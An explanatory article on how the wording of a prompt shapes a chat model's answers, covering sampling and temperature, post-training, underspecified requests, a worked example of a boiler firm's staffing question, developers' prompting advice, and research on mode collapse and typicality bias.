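# How the wording of a prompt affects what a language model produces, and why first attempts often disappoint

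## How a chat model turns a prompt into an answer

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which text is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models that their developers have trained further to reply to requests. The *prompt* is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the user's message, the conversation so far, any attached documents, and often instructions that the user never sees. The model can only infer what the user has in mind but has not included in the prompt.

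A first answer may be bland or wrong because the prompt left out the purpose of the request, because of habits the model acquired in training, because the model happened to generate a poor answer when it could as easily have generated a better one, or because it lacks the ability to do the task. These causes call for different remedies, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the model produces an answer.

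### Probabilities and sampling

Software first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary ("prompting" might become "prompt" and "ing"). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. A model is in this sense a function that maps a prompt *x* to a distribution P(*y* | *x*), the probability of each output *y* given *x*, and Liu and Chu (2026) treat it this way in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*.

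Suppose a user asks for a cat's name and the model can give only three answers, with invented scores of 2 for Luna, 1 for Milo and 0 for Biscuit. The softmax raises the number *e* to each score, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their sum to get that name's probability. Wording the request differently changes the scores, and therefore the probabilities.

| Prompt | Temperature | Luna | Milo | Biscuit |
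|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a name for my cat. | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| What should I call my cat? | 1 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Suggest a name for my cat. Her brothers are Waffle and Crumpet. | 1 | 3% | 3% | 94% |
| Suggest a name for my cat. | 0.25 | 98% | 2% | under 1% |
| Suggest a name for my cat. | 1.5 | 56% | 29% | 15% |

The software divides the scores by a setting called *temperature* before it applies the softmax. A low temperature concentrates the odds on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads them more evenly. At the limit of zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding, and the same prompt should in principle return the same answer each time. At any higher setting, the software draws tokens at random according to the odds. This produces *run-to-run variation*, meaning that the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

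Users can easily mistake this variation for an effect of wording. In the toy case at temperature 1, two runs of the first prompt give different names 49% of the time, compared with 54% for one run of the first prompt and one of its rewording. A user who rewords the prompt once and gets a new name has therefore learned almost nothing about the effect of the rewording.

Still, the rewording did shift the odds, and it is not obvious why, since the meaning stayed the same. Liu and Chu looked for the reason inside the model. Let *h* be the list of numbers that represents the prompt at some layer, and Δ*h* the difference between the lists for two prompts with the same meaning. To a first approximation, the gap between the log probabilities that the two prompts give a particular next token is at most ‖∇ log p‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖, which is how steeply the output responds to small changes in *h* multiplied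 by the distance between the prompts. An image classifier that they trained for comparison drew pictures of the same class together over most of its layers. In the language model Llama3.2-3B, prompts with the same meaning moved apart, from a distance near zero in the early layers to about 70. A larger distance allows a larger gap but does not guarantee one, so this observation alone proves little. But when the researchers forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to wording. All eleven models they tested had four billion parameters or fewer, so the explanation may not apply in the same way to the much larger models behind today's assistants.

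### From text predictor to assistant

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, they adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that went through only this first stage. Such a model continues a text rather than answering it. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said that a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might lead GPT-3 on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was guessing at the pattern of a random web page. Fortune (2022) wrote that the system might well begin writing similar phrases. That would be a sensible continuation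 if the request came from a list of exercises, but it would not help a parent who wanted an explanation.

*Post-training* turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote demonstration answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine outputs for the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to score answers so that the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the main model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained on the demonstrations.

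Raters preferred the result, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt. Two members of the team had competed to find that prompt, spending an hour each. Good prompting therefore recovered some, but far from all, of what post-training supplied. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI suggested that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

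An assistant has to infer what the user wants, and its training relied on similar guesses. The contractors who rated answers had not written most of the prompts, so they had to infer what the writer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a rater's reading could differ from the user's real intention. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When a prompt leaves its purpose open, post-training therefore favours answers that a stranger with no other context would approve of. This is one source of the *default answer*, the kind of answer a model gives most often when the prompt leaves the choice open. Another may be typicality bias, a tendency among raters to prefer familiar text regardless of its quality.

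The guess also depends on text that the user did not write. A business that builds a product on a model, the *operator*, usually places a *system prompt* before the user's message, with instructions on the assistant's task, its tone and what it should decline. The same question typed into two products therefore reaches the model as two different prompts. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, distinguishes between itself, operators and end users when it describes whom the model should help. OpenAI ranks instructions in a chain of command in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator, notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can explicitly override many of the Spec's principles, and that its guidelines are weak defaults that context can displace. Much of what a user dislikes in a first answer may therefore be a default that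 one sentence would change.

The October 2026 version of the Model Spec describes two opposite failures in guessing what a user wants. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases nobody foresaw, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for the user's. According to Mowshowitz's summary, a model given an ambiguous request should cover the possible readings where it can and ask for clarification only when necessary. The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and a model may fall short of it.

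*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a model's parameters stay fixed while a person is using it. A correction in the middle of a conversation works because it becomes part of the prompt for the next answer.

### From worked examples to reasoning models

Prompting began with models that had no post-training, and some of its best-known results date from that period. Brown and colleagues distinguished zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction, from one-shot and few-shot prompts, which add one or several solved examples before the new case. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The examples showed the model what sort of text to continue, including details that an instruction easily leaves out, without changing its parameters. Brown and colleagues noted that even a person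 asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" might not know which columns to include.

Two years later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding one sentence could improve accuracy more than giving examples of plain answers. They began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", let the model write out its working, and then fed the working back with a closing phrase that drew out the final answer. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, this raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, from 17.7% to 78.7%. Eight solved examples without working raised it only to 33.8%. The method probably helps because each new token depends on all the text before it, so the model can use intermediate results it has already written, which it can't do if it must answer at once.

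Despite its fame, the effect did not hold on every task. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On a task about whether a coin still shows heads after a series of flips, it rose from 12.8% to 91.4%, but 12.8% is far below the 50% or so expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. When Kojima and colleagues changed only the closing phrase, the score without step-by-step working rose to 53.8%. Much of the apparent gain probably arose because the scoring had not recognised the form of some answers given without that working.

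Developers have since trained models to do the step-by-step working that users previously requested in the prompt. A *reasoning model* is trained to write out intermediate working before its final answer, typically through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI released an early commercial example, o1, in 2024, and by 2026 the leading chat models reason this way or can switch to it. If *z* stands for the working, the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* is the sum over all possible workings, Σ P(*z* | *x*) P(*y* | *x*, *z*). The working is sampled at random, so two runs may work through a problem differently and reach either the same answer or different ones.

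The figures from 2020 and 2022 therefore describe outdated models. A sentence that once supplied a missing step may add little if the model has already learned that step in training. Official advice has changed accordingly. In *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI urges developers to revisit their task prompts to avoid "bloated context".

### Ways to change a prompt

A user can add *specification* to a prompt, meaning information about the purpose, reader, circumstances, limits or standard of the answer. For example, the names of the cat's brothers change the task, so the answer should change too.

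A *paraphrase* rewords the prompt but keeps its meaning, so ideally it would not change the odds of each possible answer. *Prompt sensitivity* is how much answers or scores change when the prompt is paraphrased or reformatted. For the user it is a defect, because nothing in the request explains the difference.

People also add words that carry no information about the task: praise, threats, the offer of a tip, or a role such as "you are a world-class expert". Older experiments show that such additions can do harm. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen different openings on MultiArith, using greedy decoding to rule out random sampling as a cause of the differences. Accuracy was 13.1% with "It's a beautiful day" and 17.7% with no added phrase. Accuracy also varied among near-synonyms of their most successful sentence, with 74.5% for "Let's think about this logically" and 57.5% for "Let's think"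 alone.

Some wording is hard to classify. "You are a vet" may be decoration, or it may indicate that the user wants clinical detail. "Think step by step" contains no information about any particular problem, but it instructs the model how to proceed. A workable test is whether the extra words would give a competent person reason to do the job differently. If so, they are specification, whatever their form.

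People tend to change several parts of a prompt at once. Someone dissatisfied with a two-line request writes a longer one that opens by telling the model it is an expert, names the audience and rewords the question. When the answer improves, they credit the expert role, although naming the audience may have caused the whole improvement.

### What counts as a better answer

An answer can be better because it is correct, because it fits the user's purpose, or because it is original, and it can have one of these qualities without the others. A true account of the Moon landing in the language of orbital mechanics is unsuitable for a six-year-old. The name Biscuit suits a cat with brothers named Waffle and Crumpet, but it isn't original, because most people would have thought of it.

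A change that improves a model's answers in one way can make them worse in another. When Ouyang and colleagues instructed InstructGPT to reply "I have no comment" if it was unsure, it tended to give truthful but uninformative answers. It made fewer errors but was less useful to someone who would have welcomed a good guess. Training can create the same trade-off. The process that made raters prefer InstructGPT also lowered its scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, until the researchers mixed some of the original pretraining back in.

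Originality is the easiest of these to neglect because raters are seldom asked to score it. The contractors who assessed InstructGPT gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and separately recorded whether it made things up, attempted the right task and kept to the stated limits. Their form had no entry for originality, although by their count about 57% of the requests were for generating text or brainstorming.

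## Saying what the request leaves out

A manager who asks a chat assistant "How do I keep my staff from leaving?" might run a hospital ward or a bakery, and might be losing people over pay or over one bad supervisor. A colleague would know these details, but the model has to guess them, so its answer suits an average asker. The manager usually gets a short essay on pay, recognition and flexible hours, much like the ones other managers get.

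*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines *underspecification* as leaving essential requirements out of a prompt, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". In one of its examples, a developer gives a travel assistant instructions about tone and bookings but none about visas or weather. When a customer asks for a week in China in July, the assistant may or may not warn about either. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that underspecification is common in human language. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports that non-experts, such as patients describing symptoms, are especially prone to omit key constraints, presumably because they can't tell which details matter.

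A missing detail can also make an answer wrong. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) used a language model to sort the questions in four standard tests, and the model classed 16% to 53% of each test's questions as underspecified. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "Leicester City" to the title question, which comes from one of the tests. That is a sensible reply if "the championship" means the second division of English football, but the answer key had Manchester City. When another model rewrote the unclear questions from that test to supply the missing details, GPT-4o's score, which measures word overlap with the expected answer, rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. The gain is an upper limit because the rewriting model had access to the answer key when choosing which details to add. The sorting was also rough, since the classifier matched existing labels only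 71% to 77% of the time.

### What models guess correctly

Short prompts often work because models guess many requirements correctly. To measure how many, Yang and colleagues collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. They drew these from prompts published online, a model's list of likely failures and mistakes in smaller models' outputs, and kept those that at least one of three annotators thought important. They then wrote prompts that each stated 10 of a task's requirements, and checked the outputs against all 20.

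In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary (70.7%), and lowest for those that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about the weather (22.9%). One would expect this pattern if post-training instils habits that suit most requests. The reasoning model o3-mini met about a fifth more of the unstated requirements than Llama-3.3-70B, the weakest of the three models tested, so today's models may well do better than these figures.

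Models met unstated requirements less consistently than stated ones, with more than twice as much variation from one prompt to another. An update could also make a model worse at meeting a requirement that the prompt left out. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for that. Across all the updates that Yang and colleagues examined, 5.9% of requirements got worse by more than 20% when unstated, almost twice the share when stated.

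This kind of instability is a serious problem for a company whose prompt runs thousands of times a day. Yang and colleagues think it matters less to individuals, who usually need one satisfactory answer. Their prompts were synthetic, and they did not observe real users, but their results suggest that individuals can usually let the model choose the layout but should write down whatever is specific to their case.

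### One request in three versions

Suppose the manager runs a 12-person firm that services boilers. The bare question, "How do I keep my staff from leaving?", tends to produce an answer like this one:

> *Constructed illustration of an essay-style answer:* Retaining good employees takes competitive pay, recognition and room to grow. Regular one-to-one meetings help people feel heard, and flexible working arrangements are worth considering. A positive workplace culture will also help your team feel valued.

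None of this is wrong, and someone who had never thought about the subject might find it a fair start. But it would suit almost any employer, and the manager still has to work out which suggestion applies. A fuller version adds circumstances and limits:

> I manage a 12-person firm that services boilers. Three of our six engineers left in the past year, and we have replaced them. Two blamed weekend call-outs and one left for better pay. Two engineers are on call every weekend. A contractor would take one of those two places for £400 a weekend. I can spend £24,000 a year on this. How do I keep my staff from leaving?

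A model would now probably concentrate on weekend work, and it could price the options. But the question is still open, so the answer may well be a list that includes the contractor, a pay rise, time off in lieu and a new rota. The last version keeps the facts and replaces the final question with a decision and a standard for a good answer:

> By Friday I have to choose between paying the contractor and giving the six engineers a pay rise. Recommend one and show the sums. A good answer would also tell me what could prove the recommendation wrong and how I can check that this week.

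> *Constructed illustration of a useful answer:* I would pay for the contractor, which costs £20,800 a year and cuts each engineer's call-outs from one weekend in three to one in six. The full £24,000 would fund a rise of about £4,000 each, before employer's taxes, but only one of the three people who left mentioned pay. Three people is a small sample, though, so I would ask the six engineers this week which they would choose, and give them the rise if most prefer the money.

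| Added to the prompt | Improvement in the answer |
|---|---|
| Why the three engineers left | Concentrates on weekend work and gives pay less weight |
| Six engineers, two on call each weekend | Works out the burden before and after |
| The contractor's price | Gives a yearly cost |
| The £24,000 limit | Shows how large a pay rise the firm could afford instead |
| The choice due by Friday | Makes one recommendation instead of listing options |
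| The standard for a good answer | Admits the weak evidence and proposes a check |

The firm's size, which a manager might mention first, makes no difference to this extract, though in a longer answer it might rule out advice that assumes the firm has an HR department. The engineers' reasons for leaving matter most, and a model could get them only from the prompt.

### Purpose and reader

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to one of the company's 2026 models, advises users to "give the reason, not only the request." It suggests a template that states the larger task, who it is for and what the result will let them do. A reason can cover cases that a rule leaves out. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's general guide to its current models, gives an example that replaces a bare ban on ellipses with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't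 pronounce them. A model given this explanation can also avoid other symbols the engine can't pronounce. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 tends to perform better when it has the reason, but gives no figures.

Stating a purpose can narrow the answer too far. A manager who asks whether to staff a weekend service by hiring a contractor or offering a pay rise may not learn that the service loses money and ought to close. When the purpose is in doubt, it is better to describe the problem and say that the options are open.

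Naming the reader matters most when the answer is for someone other than the user. *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide to its latest models, suggests that developers instruct the model to assume an outside audience lacks the user's background knowledge and to supply what is missing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*, OpenAI's guide for everyday users says that naming an audience or a format shapes the output far more than detailed instructions do. This is plausible, but it is OpenAI's opinion rather than a published measurement. At the boiler firm, a note to the engineers about the weekend rota should probably leave out why their former colleagues resigned, while a note to the firm's accountant should start with the £20,800.

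### Facts and limits

Anthropic proposes a test for missing facts: show the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, and if the colleague would be confused, the model will be too. A stranger would notice more omissions, because a colleague already knows, for example, that the firm has an on-call rota. The bare question about keeping staff would also pass the test, since it would confuse nobody, yet it lacks everything that made the later answer useful. It also helps to ask whether changing a given fact would change a competent adviser's answer.

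The same question shows what to leave out. OpenAI's *Prompting fundamentals* (2026), a guide for everyday users, encourages attaching background documents but warns that too much extra information can make an answer less helpful. The engineers' reasons for leaving belong in the prompt, but probably not their names or full exit interviews, which the firm may have no right to share with an outside service.

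Limits rule out answers that the user could not accept, such as a plan that costs twice the budget. The Decoder reports that OpenAI recommends one or two hard rules, such as keeping approved budget figures unchanged, instead of a script for every step. Tests by Yang and colleagues support keeping the list short. Models met 98.7% of requirements on average when a prompt stated only one. When a prompt stated 19 at once, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%. If failures were independent, which they probably are not, GPT-4o would satisfy all 19 in about one answer in twenty (0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.05).

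Some of these failures came from conflicting requirements, but many did not. GPT-4o's compliance with a request to "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3% in the longer prompts, with no obvious conflict. Yang and colleagues then had a program search for the best subset of requirements to state to Llama-3.3-70B. Compliance with the full list rose by 3.8% on average, even though the prompts were more than 40% shorter. The search tended to drop requirements the model was likely to meet anyway, such as those about format. Newer models can probably handle longer lists, but stating a requirement the model already meets still helps the user little.

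### Examples and format

An example of good output can convey a tone or level of detail that the user would struggle to describe. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, and advises varying them so that the model doesn't copy an accidental feature. If every sample memo opens with a cost, for instance, the model's memo probably will too. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), the engineer Thariq Shihipar recommends pointing the model to an existing piece of work when the user can't describe what they want, and says that source code works better than a screenshot.

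But an example also narrows what the model tries. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Shihipar reports that sample uses of a software tool limited the approaches the newer models tried. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, a guide to an earlier 2026 model family, likewise advises developers to keep examples that encode a product requirement or fix a measured fault. The two companies' advice is compatible if one separates the form of an answer from its content. The boiler firm's last memo is a good guide to how the next one should look. Another firm's retention plan is a riskier example, because the model may copy a plan designed for different problems.

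Models are best at guessing format, so users can often leave it out. They need to state it when the answer must fit somewhere, such as a single page or a spreadsheet column, or when the model's default format differs from what they want. OpenAI acknowledges in *Using GPT-6* that GPT-6 Astra favours lists and tables, and suggests wording for developers who want prose. A vague request for brevity leaves the model to decide what to cut. OpenAI advises naming what a short answer must keep, such as the conclusion, its evidence and any important caveat. Otherwise, a model given a 40-word limit for the boiler answer might cut the warning that three departures are thin evidence.

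### Having the model ask first

A user who doesn't know which facts matter can tell the model to ask for them. Older models rarely asked without being told to. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised well over half of the ambiguous ones, but many also labelled clear questions ambiguous, so their apparent skill was partly a tendency to answer "ambiguous". When simply given the questions, the models almost always answered them. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models tested included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, which are well out of date.

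OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask questions where earlier models would have made assumptions, and acknowledges that it may stop when the user expected it to continue. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI suggests having the model state reasonable, reversible assumptions and continue, stopping only in cases such as an irreversible step or a decision that belongs to the user.

Models can ask poor questions about missing information. *LHAW* (2026) describes tests in which models worked on long tasks with missing information and could question a simulated user. A model judge found that GPT-5.2 asked for too much clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Across all models, the rate of asking for too little was 26%, rising to 48% where the task failed. Poor questions may have caused some of those failures, but difficult tasks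 could also lead to both poor questions and failure.

A request for questions should therefore say what the questions are for. Shihipar's field guide suggests having the model interview the user one question at a time, starting with those whose answers would change the design of the software. The manager could write: "Before you advise me, ask up to three questions whose answers would change your advice." A capable model would very likely ask why the engineers left. This adds at least one exchange and helps only if the manager knows the answers. For a small task, it is usually quicker if the model states its assumptions and the user corrects any that are wrong. Supplying details over several messages is different, because the model has already replied without them.

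### A comparison of bare and fuller prompts

*Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared a bare prompt, a fuller one written from a checklist, and a bare one that also told the model to ask questions first. The checklist covered the model's role or rules, the context and the format of the answer. Three people each tested one assistant (ChatGPT, Claude or Grok) on summarising, explaining, planning and coding, which gave 24 trials for each kind of prompt. For planning, the bare prompt was "Plan a vacation in Europe", while the checklist version specified seven days, two adults, about $2,500, vegetarian-friendly food and no driving. Raters from the project gave each answer 0 to 2 points for each of task completion, correctness, compliance with stated requirements and clarity, for a maximum of 8.

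| Prompt | Mean score | Mean score without coding | Mean turns | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 5.67 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 962 |
| Checklist | 7.50 | 7.39 | 1.00 | 683 |
| Questions first | 6.67 | 7.06 | 1.96 | 937 |

The checklist prompt scored higher than the bare one in 20 of the 24 pairs, tied in one and scored lower in three. The coding results exaggerate its advantage because the two prompts set different tasks. The bare prompt was "Generate code for user input", while the checklist prompt asked for a Python program that tests whether a string is a palindrome, which nobody could have inferred from the bare version. Without coding, the gap shrinks from 1.83 points to 1.39. There is even weaker evidence that the checklist saves tokens, since about two thirds of the saving comes from a single coding trial on Grok, which used 4,682 tokens with the bare prompt and 224 with the checklist.

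The raters knew which prompt had produced each answer, and Ghosh acknowledges the lack of independent blind scoring. The study also didn't test the parts of the checklist separately. Although the checklist mentions roles, none of the four checklist prompts in the paper's appendix gives the model one, so the results don't show whether telling a model "you are an expert" helps. They do support the modest claim that people who state what they want get answers closer to it, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

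Asking questions first helped some assistants more than others. Claude scored slightly higher that way than with the checklist (7.38 against 7.25), but Grok scored much lower (5.50 against 7.38). Grok's questions were often relevant, yet its final answers sometimes strayed from the task.

### How the developers' advice has changed

The Decoder's *OpenAI releases prompt guide for better ChatGPT and LLM performance* summarised an earlier OpenAI guide, which recommended giving the model a role, specifying the steps and providing examples. OpenAI's newer guide for everyday users suggests four optional parts for a prompt: a goal, context, an output format and boundaries. The Decoder reports that OpenAI now advises starting with the desired result and describing the process only when it matters. Anthropic still recommends giving the model a role in the system prompt, but it also prefers general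 instructions to prescribed steps when the model has to reason.

Anthropic has withdrawn several older techniques. Developers used to write the opening words of Claude's reply and let the model continue, much as Kojima and colleagues did with "Let's think step by step". Since the Claude 4.6 models, such a request returns an error. Commands like "CRITICAL: You MUST" once helped when a model used a tool too rarely, but they can make Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use it too often, so Anthropic advises plain wording. Anthropic still recommends asking most models to check their work, but it tells developers to delete that instruction for Claude Opus 5, which checks without being asked and may check too much if the instruction stays.

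Both companies also report good results from cutting their own prompts. Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, and Shihipar reports no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. OpenAI found that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests and cut token use by 41–66%. The companies were trimming long sets of standing instructions about how a model should work, many of them repetitive or conflicting, so neither result means that the boiler manager should return to the bare question. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI still asks developers to supply background knowledge of the field, hard limits and criteria for success.

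Whether a prompt should ask for brevity now depends on the model. Anthropic recommends asking Claude Opus 5 explicitly for concise answers, because its replies can run long. OpenAI recommends reconsidering "be concise" for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is already brief by default. Someone reusing a prompt written for an older model should therefore keep the facts in it but try it without the old instructions about style and method.

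## Getting beyond the standard answer to an open-ended request

A prompt can contain every relevant fact and still allow many good answers. If the boiler firm's manager asks for a slogan to paint on the vans, hundreds of slogans would do, yet ten requests would probably produce ten variations on one or two ideas. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows three answers to a request for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara vanishes, her side of the bed is cold, and a man called Liam is left puzzled. Each story is competent, and a reader who saw only one would notice nothing wrong.

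Researchers call this narrowing *mode collapse*. The mode of a distribution is its most probable value, and a collapsed model gives answers near the mode far more often than the range of good answers would justify. Adding facts fixes an underspecified prompt by ruling out some answers, but the model still tends to pick the most likely of those that remain.

### How alike the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between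 the model's answers exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues report that the 1,250 answers formed just two clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reject that description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and had a language model record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6% (some answers offered several comparisons). In a set of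 answers that Jiang's team shared with them, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. Both sets have one dominant idea and many rare ones.

An ordinary prompt rarely produces a fresh metaphor, but it does produce some, so a better prompt might bring out more of them. Time was also an extreme choice of topic, because each model's answers were more similar to one another for time than for any of the other eleven topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

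Their second objection is that Jiang and colleagues used too low a baseline, the similarity between answers to different requests, which is about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher because they share a subject and a vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. The answers do converge, but a score of 0.8 makes the convergence look larger than it is.

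The most useful comparison would be with people, but nobody has yet provided it. The metaphor of time as a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and a large group of human writers might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

One-word answers avoid the trouble with embeddings because they can be compared by exact match. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) does this for a panel that includes recent models such as Claude Fable 5. Asked to name a tree, the models said "oak" 94% of the time. Asked to pick a word, they said "serendipity" 41% of the time. The paper has no human baseline either, but it is hard to believe that two in five people would choose "serendipity" when they could say any word.

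### How a taste for the familiar narrows the answers

Zhang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the people who rate answers during post-training. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and judge easy-to-read text to be truer and better. If raters have this *typicality bias*, they will score the more familiar of two equally good answers slightly higher, and training will amplify the difference.

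The argument starts from the reward *r* that an answer *y* to a prompt *x* receives:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real merit. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before training on ratings, and the probability it gives an answer is a proxy for how familiar the answer is. The weight α measures how much raters reward familiarity, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt.

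Training looks for the distribution π that maximises the average of *r* minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). The second term is the penalty for drifting from the reference model, where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has a known solution, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Substituting the reward from the first equation turns the familiarity term into a further factor of π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The result is:

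π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so their relative probabilities depend only on the reference probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β. Any positive α makes that power greater than 1, which favours the answers that were already more probable. Suppose three slogans are equally good and α is twice β, so the power is 3.

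| Slogan | Probability before | Cubed | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

Before training, two requests would return the same slogan 38% of the time. After training, they would do so 64% of the time, even though raters judged the slogans equally good.

Cubing the probabilities would have the same effect as lowering the temperature to one third if temperature acted on whole answers. A user can't undo the cubing by raising the temperature, because temperature acts on one token at a time and raising it makes nonsensical tokens more likely along with fresh ones.

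Zhang and colleagues tested whether α is positive using HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. They took 6,874 pairs in which raters had judged both answers to the same prompt equally correct, and calculated each answer's probability under two large base models (models with pretraining only). Raters tended to score the more probable answer as more helpful, and the estimated α was 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for the other.

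This is good evidence that the bias exists but weaker evidence of its size. Equally correct answers may differ in other ways, such as clarity. Clear prose is more predictable, so part of α may reflect readers' reasonable preference for it. The estimates also can't be put directly into the formula, because they use the average log probability per token while the derivation uses the whole answer, and because β varies with the developer's settings. The power of 3 in the example is therefore only an illustration.

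### Favourites that the model already had

The formula amplifies the reference model's favourites but doesn't explain where they came from. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that they come from pretraining. They followed two families of open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, through post-training. Answers to open-ended requests were already strikingly similar after the training on demonstrations, and the later stages made them only modestly more similar.

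*Verbalized Sampling* itself reports figures consistent with this. It measures the variety of poems from a 70-billion-parameter Tülu model as 100% minus their average similarity. Variety fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after training on demonstrations, then to 10.8% after training on ranked answers. About 25 of the 35 points were lost before training used raters' preferences. Raters' typicality bias can explain only the later loss, though the people who write demonstrations may well share that bias.

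Fortier and colleagues then tested whether training data could change which answers a model gives most often. They trained a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 950 general examples of requests and answers plus 30 examples of metaphors. None of the 30 was about the five topics they planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. When they asked for 100 metaphors on each topic, the model still produced one metaphor clearly more often than any other for every topic except hope.

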